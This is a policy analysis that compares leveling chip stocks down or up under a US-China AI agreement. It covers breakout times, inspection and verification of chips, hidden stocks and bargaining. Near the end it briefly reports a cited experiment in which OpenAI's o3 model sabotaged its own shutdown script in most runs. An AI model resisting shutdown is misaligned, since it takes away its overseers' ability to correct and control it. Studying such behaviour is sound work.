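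Parity also changes who gains from an attack. A lagging state with a fifth of the leader's chips would have to destroy 80% of the leader's stock to catch up. If the two had equal stocks, any successful attack on chips would put the attacker ahead. Parity by either route would therefore give the lagging state less reason to attack out of desperation, but would make it easier for either state to gain an advantage by attacking.

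The smaller the equal stocks, the more time a government has to respond to a violation. If the government takes 20 days to discover one, it still has months to respond after leveling down, but only nine days after leveling up. In nine days it could hardly check the evidence and try sanctions first, so it might plan to attack on suspicion. Leveling down is therefore better for anyone who intends to rely on sabotage.

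### If the agreement collapses

After a collapse, both states could race openly with whatever chips they had. The only published estimates of how much faster large stocks would make that race are the ones Forethought gives for Plan A, which use the AI Futures Project's ratio of five times the speed for ten times the chips. As a formula, this is

**increase in speed = (increase in chip stock)^0.7**

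The chip stocks in the worked example are much smaller than Plan A's. They allow a more modest comparison, which also has to include new chips. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take 12 months with 10 million H100e, and both states start with equally good models. As in the earlier comparison of their factories, the leading state receives a million new H100e a month and the lagging state receives 40,000.

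| Stock per side at the collapse | Either state without new chips | Leading state with new chips | Lagging state with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million H100e | 37.0 months | 13.5 months | 30.7 months |
| 5 million | 19.5 months | 11.5 months | 18.5 months |
| 10 million | 12.0 months | 9.2 months | 11.8 months |

If no new chips are made, leveling down delays the first superintelligence by 25 months compared with leveling up. If the leading state's chip factories are running, the delay is only about four months. Small chip stocks do little to slow a renewed race unless the agreement has also kept the factories small.

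Someone who worries about domination would read the same figures differently. After leveling down, the leading state would finish 17 months before the lagging state because it could rebuild much faster. After leveling up, its lead would be less than three months. If each government feared the other's dominance, China would therefore have good reason to want large stocks in place before any collapse, and the United States would want small ones.

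Large stocks of chips also increase the number of projects that could start a dangerous explosion. Forethought argues that this could itself cause the collapse, since a government that suspects any project of secretly attempting one may decide to start one first.

The plan's defenders expect secret projects to be small. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them estimates that a project using illegally diverted chips would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the formula above, its explosion would be about 11 times slower than theirs would have been. This estimate is reassuring about smuggling, but it doesn't cover a government that openly takes over its legal data centers.

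How much a faster race would add to total risk depends on how dangerous a slower one would be. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster can add little risk. But if the risk is only 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent the explosion, a large buildup could create a new danger.

In the scenario, the agreement has a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment. If all of that is counted as collapse, and a renewed race would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time with small stocks and 50% of the time with large ones, the buildup would add 19 percentage points to the total risk. To offset this, it would have to lower the risk by 37 points in the cases where the agreement survives. For a pessimist who puts the chances of catastrophe in a renewed race at 95% and 99%, a reduction of less than four points would be enough.

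## What inspectors must count and watch under each route

Under either route, inspectors must first establish how many chips each state has. If the states level down, inspectors must then verify that most of the world's largest chip stock is gone. Leveling up requires them to track millions of new chips to their destinations and then monitor five times as many chips for as long as the agreement lasts.

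### The tasks in order

In the worked example, leveling down to 2 million H100e would take five steps:

1. Both states declare every chip and site, 10 million H100e on one side and 2 million on the other.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with sales records and count chips at the sites.
3. Inspectors and intelligence agencies search for chips that either state left out.
4. Inspectors watch the leading state remove 8 million H100e and record each chip.
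5. Inspectors monitor the 4 million that remain, and any replacements.

Leveling up to 10 million would begin with the same declarations, comparison and search. Inspectors would then track 8 million new H100e from the factory to the lagging state's data centers, check that both states stop at the ceiling, and monitor 20 million H100e from then on. If chips last about five years, inspectors would also track 4 million H100e of replacement chips a year, compared with 800,000 after leveling down.

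The baseline could follow the register in Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft, which would have each party list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and update the list every 90 days. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. An earlier proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), would allow data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and elimination sites, or briefly in transit between them. Under such a rule, a large group of chips anywhere else would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips were doing.

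Destruction is the easiest kind of removal to verify. Inspectors match each chip to the register, watch the owner destroy it, issue a certificate and never have to count it again. The MIRI draft also bans salvaging parts without permission. If chips are sealed in storage instead, someone has to keep checking the seals indefinitely. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. But if the leading state sealed its 8 million surplus H100e, inspectors would have to watch 12 million instead of 4 million, and leveling down would lose much of its inspection advantage.

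The choice between the routes is unlikely to depend on the number of inspectors. If an average site held 100,000 H100e, there would be 40 sites after leveling down and 200 after leveling up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, leveling down would require 80 inspectors and leveling up would require 400. In Gan's model the burden of monitoring is decisive, but most of that burden would probably come from equipment, interrupted work and exposed secrets.

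### If inspectors miss 1%

Suppose that inspectors miss 1% of the leading state's original stock. That leaves 100,000 H100e hidden, whichever route the agreement takes. How much they help a violator depends on the ceiling:

| | Ceiling of 2 million H100e | Ceiling of 10 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips as a share of the ceiling | 5% | 1% |
| Breakout time without them | 145 days | 29 days |
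| Time they save | 7 days | 7 hours |

The hidden chips alone would need about eight years to complete the forbidden run of 10²⁸ operations, and many would wear out before then. The error therefore matters more for the balance between the two states than for the risk of a quick breakout by a secret project.

Better algorithms could change that. If the computation needed kept falling by a factor of three each year and the secret project could use the new methods, it could wait two years before starting and would finish a little under three years after the agreement. By then the states' declared chips could do the same work even faster, but inspectors would be watching them.

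How many chips inspectors can afford to miss depends on the size of the forbidden run:

**hidden chips needed = computation needed ÷ (useful speed per chip × time available)**

With two years available and the speed assumed in the worked example, the formula gives:

| Forbidden run | Hidden H100e needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|
| 10²⁸ operations | 400,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 4,000 |
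| 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft | 40 |

For the largest run, inspectors could miss 1% of the leading state's stock, or even 3%, and still have two years to find the rest. For the limit in the MIRI draft, they would have to find practically everything. (The draft's own cutoff of 16 H100e assumes that chips run faster.)

The lagging state's baseline is smaller but much less certain. Epoch AI's 90% range for chips smuggled into China is about 1.3 million H100e wide, which is 13 times the 1% error.

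An error in the lagging state's declaration does extra damage under leveling down, because that declaration sets the level to which the leader must cut. If the lagging state has 2 million H100e but hides 500,000, the leader cuts to 1.5 million instead of 2 million and ends up 500,000 behind. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to hide chips by agreeing on a fixed ceiling before either state declares its stock.

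Under leveling up, the lagging state has less reason to hide chips. It is allowed up to 10 million H100e, so it could declare its smuggled chips and count them towards the ceiling without giving any up. An amnesty for the owners would help, since private companies hold many of the smuggled chips.

### Finding chips that already exist

The search for hidden chips is the inspection task most likely to fail. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing a chip agreement into three problems: stopping misuse at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips outside it. They compare eight proposals and conclude that most attention has gone to monitored sites. As the forbidden run gets smaller, the search for hidden chips becomes impractical before the other two tasks do, because a smaller run needs fewer chips and small sites look like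 ordinary buildings.

Sales records are a good place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch AI's worldwide data to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster today.

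Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A catalog of large data centers compiled from public sources covers only 15% of the world total, though its compilers weren't trying to find the smaller ones. Delivery records can also differ from counts at the sites. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Inspectors can use a gap like this, of about 50,000 processors, to decide where to look first, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

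Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 H100e look like those on a hospital or an office block, and 100 H100e fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They think most sites above 10,000 H100e would be found if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try to hide them, they could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the largest of these would be hard to conceal. These limits come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

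Inspectors can also use imagery to correct declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with pictures of two large sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee. The announcements did not always match the visible construction, so inspectors should not base their baseline on company statements alone.

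The MIRI draft's appendix on finding chips combines satellites with sales records, electricity data, informants and visits, and starts with the largest clusters:

| Clusters larger than | Deadline for registration | Time for a cluster of that size to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

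Each deadline falls at about the time when the smallest cluster in its class could finish a prohibited run. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need less than three hours, so Scher and colleagues rely on governments having found the largest sites before the agreement begins. The schedule is also hard to reconcile with the draft's main text, which gives parties 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16 H100e.

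Most chips would come under inspection within days, because a few large sites hold most of them. The rest would be a particular problem in China, where many smuggled chips arrive in small lots. Epoch AI cites one seller whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A lot of that size matters little if the forbidden run needs 10²⁸ operations, unless someone collects thousands of such lots.

Someone could also link small sites together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI's study of verification, warns that advances in distributed training may let many data centers act as one, including some with only about 5,000 chips. It therefore recommends counting and tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Chips are easier to track because they come from only a few factories, while a data center can be almost anywhere.

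### How large a secret project could be

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed estimate of how much computing power China could hide. It assumes that the United States enforces Plan A competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Under those assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, with a median of about 1.5 million H100e. The estimate does not account for chips that inspectors might find later. In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project, that project has about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

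Percentages of the world total can make the search look more successful than it is. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips in monitored sites. But China has only 8% of the world's chips before the deal, so if it hid 1.4% of the world total, it would be hiding more than a sixth of its own stock.

A secret project with 500,000 H100e could finish the worked example's forbidden run in about 19 months. The AI Futures Project expects such a project to take more than a decade to reach superintelligence, because it would need years of research as well as a large training run. About half of the 200 million H100e would be used for AI research, giving declared developers about 200 times as much computing power for research as the secret project.

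One reader of the scenario doubted that a project would need ten years to do what open developers were about to finish in one, especially if it could read their published algorithms. A co-author replied that computing power drives much of the progress, and that limiting leaks is a main reason Plan A adds chips and holds back algorithms. That is a reasonable defense of letting chip stocks grow, but requiring companies to publish their research undermines it.

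The author also thought inspectors would very likely detect a project of this size. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, it would draw about 700 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide at one site. The author was most confident that nobody could still be running such a project by 2040, but that confidence depends on future lie detectors and better monitoring technology.

### Following new chips

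Leveling up would add 8 million H100e to the lagging state's stock. If 1% of them went missing on the way, 80,000 would escape inspection, almost as many as in the 1% error above. Inspectors have a better chance of preventing this loss because they know where new chips are made. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory for leading AI chips and that TSMC dominates their advanced packaging. They judge secret factories for such chips infeasible today.

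Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would begin when factories make the memory and processors, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reach a declared site. If the lagging state bought its chips abroad, most of this monitoring would take place outside its territory. If it made its own, foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC and Chinese memory makers, and searching for undeclared factories would matter much more.

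Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe an American sales network with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world, and they consider it impractical to trace every sale. An agreement could avoid much of this problem by requiring factories to ship directly to declared data centers.

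They also rate methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check where chips are:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing shipping documents | Low | Little | Relatively established |
| Visiting the site | High | Extensive | Established |
| Live video tour led by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Relatively established |
| Asking at short notice for a chip's return | High | Moderate | New |
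| Measuring signal delay | High | Little | New |

The last method works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The check does not work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

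Avellar and Grunewald rate these methods for use against companies and smugglers, but a government would be a stronger opponent. Even smugglers have allegedly deceived inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that inspectors on site were shown non-working replicas of servers that had already been shipped to China. Inspectors therefore have to test equipment as well as look at it. They also need a record of what each site should currently hold, which American export records don't provide because they show only total shipments.

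American authorities have hidden location trackers in some AI chip shipments, according to Fortune (2025), which cites a Reuters investigation. They do this only for selected shipments under investigation, so the practice offers little help in tracking millions of chips.

Once chips are in place, random checks can show whether they have stayed there:

**chance of noticing nothing = (1 − share of chips missing)^(number of chips checked)**

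If 100,000 H100e left a registered stock of 2 million, 5% would be missing, and inspectors who checked 60 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of noticing. With a stock of 10 million, they would need to check about 300. Both samples are small, so the larger stock after leveling up does not seriously hinder this kind of check. But inspectors need access to every site, and random checks of registered chips cannot reveal unregistered ones.

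### Checking what the chips do

A state could keep all its chips where it declared them and still use them for a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore have to tell training from permitted work without reading everything on the machines. The technology for this task is the furthest behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware-based methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature.

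Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. Software trained on such measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But Ansari notes that the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who tries to disguise a training run. Disguising one would be harder if chips had built-in meters to count operations. Those meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so inspectors under a treaty signed today might have to wait five and a half to eight years for them.

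Limits on cable speed could be ready much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a finished model's text answers but not the traffic of a training run. This needs only minor changes to existing technology and gives inspectors no view of the code. But it does not show what a finished model is doing, and Scher and colleagues warn that checking for dangerous research by existing models is much harder than checking for new training. After leveling up, five times as many chips would be available for such research.

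Inspectors could also ask operators to log every job, then rerun a few to check that the results match. Both states would need to trust the data center that does the reruns not to leak secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes such a center, together with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centers, and estimates that inspectors could verify rules for data centers within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *Introducing Plan A* more optimistically predicts suitable monitoring technology in one to two years. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that owners could add to existing hardware and that keeps confidential data inside the monitored site, but the design has not yet been tested in a laboratory.

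Many AI chips already contain a protected area that can run approved code and keep the data private. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers these areas promising for monitoring but finds it unclear whether their security assumptions are acceptable. The main concern is that a state physically holds its own chips and can spend heavily on breaking their protections.

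Until better tools are ready, inspectors' only reliable method is to have the owner switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. Under leveling up, much of the cost would fall on the lagging state, which could buy 8 million H100e and then have to leave them idle. A slower buildup would reduce that risk and let factories build monitoring devices into the new chips. Owners would have to add the devices to old chips, which Scher and colleagues think they could do in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

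### Who has to open up

Under leveling down, inspectors examine mostly the leading state, because it owns five-sixths of the chips in the first declaration and only its chips are removed. The lagging state must still accept inspection, because its declaration sets the common level and its hidden stock is harder to estimate than the leader's. Under leveling up, both states open large stocks to permanent inspection, and the lagging state may also have to open its chip factories.

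Inspections can threaten the state that accepts them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information against it. If any monitoring thorough enough to assure the rival would also reveal too much, the states cannot agree on an inspection system, even if both would be better off with fewer arms. They find this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programs after 1991.

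A register of data centers could serve as a list of targets, which is more dangerous for a state with fewer chips. If each site holds 100,000 H100e, a state that lost one site would lose 5% of its chips after leveling down and 1% after leveling up. Leveling down also requires a more accurate count, and therefore more openness, because the same number of hidden chips gives a larger advantage when stocks are small. Spreading the chips over more sites would reduce the damage from each attack but give inspectors more places to visit.

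Coe and Vaynman's objection is weaker for the locations of very large data centers, which are already visible in satellite images. It is strongest for the work inside them, including unreleased models, customers' data and military projects. Inspectors in Chinese chip factories might also learn which foreign machines or materials China depends on most. That knowledge would help Washington tighten its export controls if the agreement failed.

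Cryptography could protect some of these secrets. An article on Lawfare describes techniques that let one state run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A state could use them to show that a declared job was permitted, but not that it had no other chips, so inspectors searching for hidden stock would still have to look in places that governments would rather keep closed. Signal-delay checks could be less intrusive, revealing only a chip's approximate location.

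To help protect both governments' secrets, the MIRI draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, but those sites are also where a government could most easily run a secret project. The draft lets parties request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, up to 20 times a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours of the decision. But the Executive Council must approve each request by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies.

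## What the leading state gains and gives up on each route

On either route to parity, the leading state would give up an advantage in return for promises it can only partly check. Many people in Washington think it should refuse both routes.

### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

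Anthropic wants the long lead mainly so that democracies can set the rules for powerful AI before an authoritarian government can use it for repression or hacking. It also expects a long lead to make AI safer, because a close race leads companies to rush releases and makes governments hesitate to regulate them. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the United States is far ahead.

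Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrain, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The point about rushed releases is still good, and it matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which rivals who know each other's capabilities take more risk as the gap narrows. But the point applies to companies that are free to race. If both sides kept an agreement, neither could release a forbidden model, however close the other came.

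A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for safety. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can do this, because it could slow its research and still keep its real advantage over China, which is about nine times as much computing power. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research 1.9 times as fast. If China put half its chips into research, an American laboratory could match that effort with a small part of the national stock. The United States would then still have about 17 times as much computing power as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

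Parity by either route would remove this cushion. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so the fivefold lead in the worked example makes research about 2.2 times as fast. With equal chip stocks, a leader that slowed down for safety would fall behind unless its rival slowed down too. But a slowdown by one country doesn't stop the other from reaching a dangerous capability a few years later. Parrack's plan is therefore a better fit for people who fear domination than for people who fear any system above a fixed threshold.

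### A fixed ratio in place of a ceiling

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes a proposal by Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China. He wants officials to approve chip exports only while American data centers have at least ten times as much computing power as China's. The essay recommends a slightly looser ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, which would let American companies keep some Chinese customers.

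Such a rule needs an accurate count of China's chips, which nobody has. AI Frontiers puts the present ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, while Epoch AI's shares of world computing power imply about 7 to 1. Moolenaar's rule might allow sales under the first estimate but would forbid them all under the second. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If those were all Ascend 910Cs, the difference would equal about 460,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of China's stock. Moolenaar suggests a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies, but AI Frontiers points out that one wrong figure would then govern a year of orders, and the chips sold would keep working long after anyone corrected it.

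A ratio also doesn't limit how many chips exist. If the American stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a rival held to exactly a tenth of it would have as many chips in two and a half years as the United States has today. Both states' breakout times would keep shrinking while the ratio stayed at 10 to 1. Moolenaar's rule protects the leader's relative position, as he intends, but it can't replace a ceiling for anyone worried about how quickly a state could finish a forbidden run.

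### The objection to counting chips at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, reject limits of any kind. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They think inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, trained models, engineers or electricity. They say the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the part of the article containing this argument.

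They are right that a count of chips doesn't show what the chips are doing, and inspectors' tools are least ready for finding that out. But chips can be counted, and the alternative they propose depends on it. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which means tracking both around the world, and they concede that current enforcement has serious gaps. A government that couldn't track chips well enough for a treaty would also struggle to keep them away from smugglers, and it would have no inspectors in China to help.

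Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party could quietly make sure that Chinese companies did not. If they are right, the treaty would constrain the United States much more than China. This objection is strongest against leveling down, because hidden chips give a cheater a larger advantage when the permitted stocks are small.

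Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should move as quickly as possible. But they describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and they take such behavior seriously. Moving quickly may protect the United States from China, but it doesn't protect the country from an AI system it can't control.

### What China would settle for

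In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowdown of frontier development. They base this on their premise that China won't accept permanent second place.

Throttling most plausibly means restricting the computing power that China can buy, rent or smuggle, because that is the part of Chinese AI development Washington controls most. The threat of these restrictions gives China a reason to sign the deal, and being treated equally under it would encourage China to stay. Parity by either route would meet China's condition. A deal that began with China behind might also meet it, as long as China had a dependable path to equality, but a permanent 10 to 1 ratio clearly would not.

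Some Chinese commentary fits the premise. In September, American technology leaders called for a slowdown, while the Speaker of the House opposed any moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who saw both positions as attempts to contain China. The article appeared in the Global Times, a party newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders would privately accept.

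*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, bears on how much throttling could hurt. It compares two American policies. In one, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington strictly enforces its controls and withdraws the licenses for selling chips to China.

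| Ratio of American to Chinese computing power | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. That is plausible given a separate forecast from the Institute for Progress, which expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027 and another 7% from smuggling. Removing both would raise a 6:1 ratio to about 10:1, even before Washington stopped any legal sales.

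The threat is serious, but it could become much weaker. If Chinese factories do well, strict enforcement would leave the United States only five times ahead in 2030, compared with three times under the transactional approach. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that America's control over chips and chipmaking tools has a half-life of five to ten years. A leader that intends to trade this control for an agreement should do so before losing it.

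Beijing can also make threats. During the 2025 trade war, its restrictions on exports of minerals that American industry needs helped pressure Washington into backing down. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips and military equipment, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Throttling could therefore start a trade war before it led to a treaty.

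Supporters of throttling disagree about its purpose. Anthropic wants tight controls to lengthen the US lead. In Goldstein and Salib's bargain, the United States has to be willing to relax the controls once China agrees, because China gains nothing by agreeing if they stay in place. The two policies would look the same at first, so China would have trouble telling which one it faced.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the Chinese government has little willingness to make or keep robust commitments on AI safety. If that is true, China might sign an agreement under pressure but do little to comply with it.

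### What a cut would cost and what a buildup would earn

The costs of a cut would fall mostly on a few companies that are spending at a remarkable rate. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion:

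| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195 to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135 to $145 billion |

Some of this money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but data centers account for most of the recent growth. The International Energy Agency's figures agree closely. It counted more than $400 billion of capital spending by five technology companies in 2025 and expected a 75% increase in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

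The real cut would probably be larger than the 8 million H100e in the worked example. If the United States has about 15 million H100e and China about 2 million, the United States would have to remove 13 million to match China. The earlier estimate used a cost of about $7,000 for each chip left idle for a year and up to $140,000 for each one scrapped. At those rates, idling 13 million chips would cost about $91 billion a year, and scrapping them could cost as much as $1.8 trillion. The scrapping figure is close to everything the four companies have ever spent on buildings and equipment, which Fitzgerald puts at just over $2 trillion. It is surely too high, because newer chips need less power and fewer buildings than the calculation assumes, but even a quarter of it would be a huge loss.

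Paying customers use many of these chips. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses in October. A cut would force providers to ration access or raise prices, and hospitals and software companies could lose services they depend on. The government would probably also have to compensate the chips' owners. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, although lawyers would argue over whether a ban on running chips counts as taking them.

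Under a buildup, the leading state keeps its existing chips, and American companies could sell the lagging state the new ones. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H100e, 8 million would bring in $200 billion. If Washington took a quarter of that, as it does under the current arrangement for Nvidia's sales, the Treasury would receive $50 billion. The $200 billion is less than the four companies spent in the third quarter.

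A fixed ceiling would also end most of the industry's growth. Without an agreement, a leading state with 10 million H100e would add about 15 million over the next year at the recent growth rate, and a lagging state with 2 million would add about 3 million. The two routes would change those purchases as follows, assuming that chips last five years:

| | No agreement | Leveling down to 2 million | Leveling up to 10 million |
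|---|---|---|---|
| Working chips the leading state removes | None | 8 million | None |
| Its purchases in the next year | 15 million | 400,000 | 2 million |
| The lagging state's purchases in the next year | 3 million | 400,000 | 8.4 million |
| Both states' purchases in later years | Growing | 800,000 a year | 4 million a year |
| Leading state's advantage in research speed | 2.2 times | None | None |

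Even in the year of the buildup, chip makers would sell about 10 million H100e, compared with 18 million without an agreement. Afterwards they would sell only replacements. Leveling up would therefore cost American industry much less than leveling down, but chip makers would earn more from it than without an agreement only if the ceiling kept rising, as it does in Plan A.

The leading state also gives something up by keeping its lead. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that the current controls let important technology leak to China while reducing American companies' incentive to invest. Chip makers lose a large market, and smugglers supply part of it instead.

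Each route would have different supporters in Washington. Chip makers would prefer to sell to China, and their lobbying has already helped loosen export controls. Cloud companies would resist a cut more strongly than anyone, but they would also gain little from helping a Chinese competitor expand.

### Why a weaker leader might not trust the agreement

Money could compensate companies for their chips, but compensating the state for its lost power would be harder. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. James Fearon showed in 1995 that two states may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both, because one of them is getting stronger and can't bind itself to keep the bargain later. Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006, showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and fast that the rising state can't offer enough now to make up for what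 the declining state stands to lose later.

Parity shifts power away from the leader, which is strongest when it signs. Once the chip stocks are equal, China might demand more favorable terms or break out, and the United States would have fewer ways to respond. Even if Beijing intended to keep the agreement, it might be unable to prove that a future government would.

A simple calculation shows how much trust the leader needs. Let *A* be the value to the leader of an agreement that holds, R₀ the value of racing now with its lead intact, and R₁ the value of racing later if the agreement fails after the lead has gone. Signing makes sense only if

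**chance that the rival complies ≥ (R₀ − R₁) ÷ (A − R₁)**

Suppose that *A* is 100, R₀ is 60 and R₁ is 30. The leader must then believe that its rival is at least 43% likely to comply. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows where people disagree:

| The leader's view | A | R₀ | R₁ | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A race with a lead would go almost as well as an agreement | 100 | 90 | 30 | 86% |
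| A race with a lead would go moderately well | 100 | 60 | 30 | 43% |
| Any race would probably end in catastrophe | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% |

Dodge and Hochberg would be near the top of this table, and someone who expects a race to end in extinction would be near the bottom. The two sides could agree on how likely China is to cheat and still disagree about whether to sign.

The routes differ mainly in R₁, the leader's position if the agreement fails. After leveling down, the leading state could still rebuild faster than its rival, as long as its chip factories were running. If that raised R₁ from 30 to 45, the leader would need only a 27% chance of compliance. But the cut also destroys useful assets, which makes the agreement less valuable. If *A* fell from 100 to 90, the required chance would rise to 33%. Destroying the factories as well would remove the leader's rebuilding advantage, and if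 R₁ fell back to 30, the leader would need a 50% chance.

If the leading state levels up the lagging state through ordinary chip sales, the lagging state keeps the chips when the agreement fails, so R₁ stays low. Chips that stop working without a code from the leading state would help a great deal. If they raised R₁ to 50, a 20% chance of compliance would be enough. Renting out the chips would have the same effect without new technology.

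### Who moves first

On both routes, the leader makes a physical contribution early, either by removing its own chips or by delivering chips to the lagging state. The lagging state mostly promises not to do something for many years. The leader can reduce its risk by dividing its contribution into smaller steps, so that it can stop if the lagging state breaks its promise.

Suppose the leader in the middle row of the table above gave up its advantage in six equal steps, with its fallback value dropping from 60 to 30 five points at a time. If its rival were equally likely to cheat at each step, the leader could accept the plan with about an 80% chance of compliance per step. The chance that the rival complies at all six steps would then be 26%, compared with the 43% chance of compliance the leader would need if it gave up its whole advantage at once.

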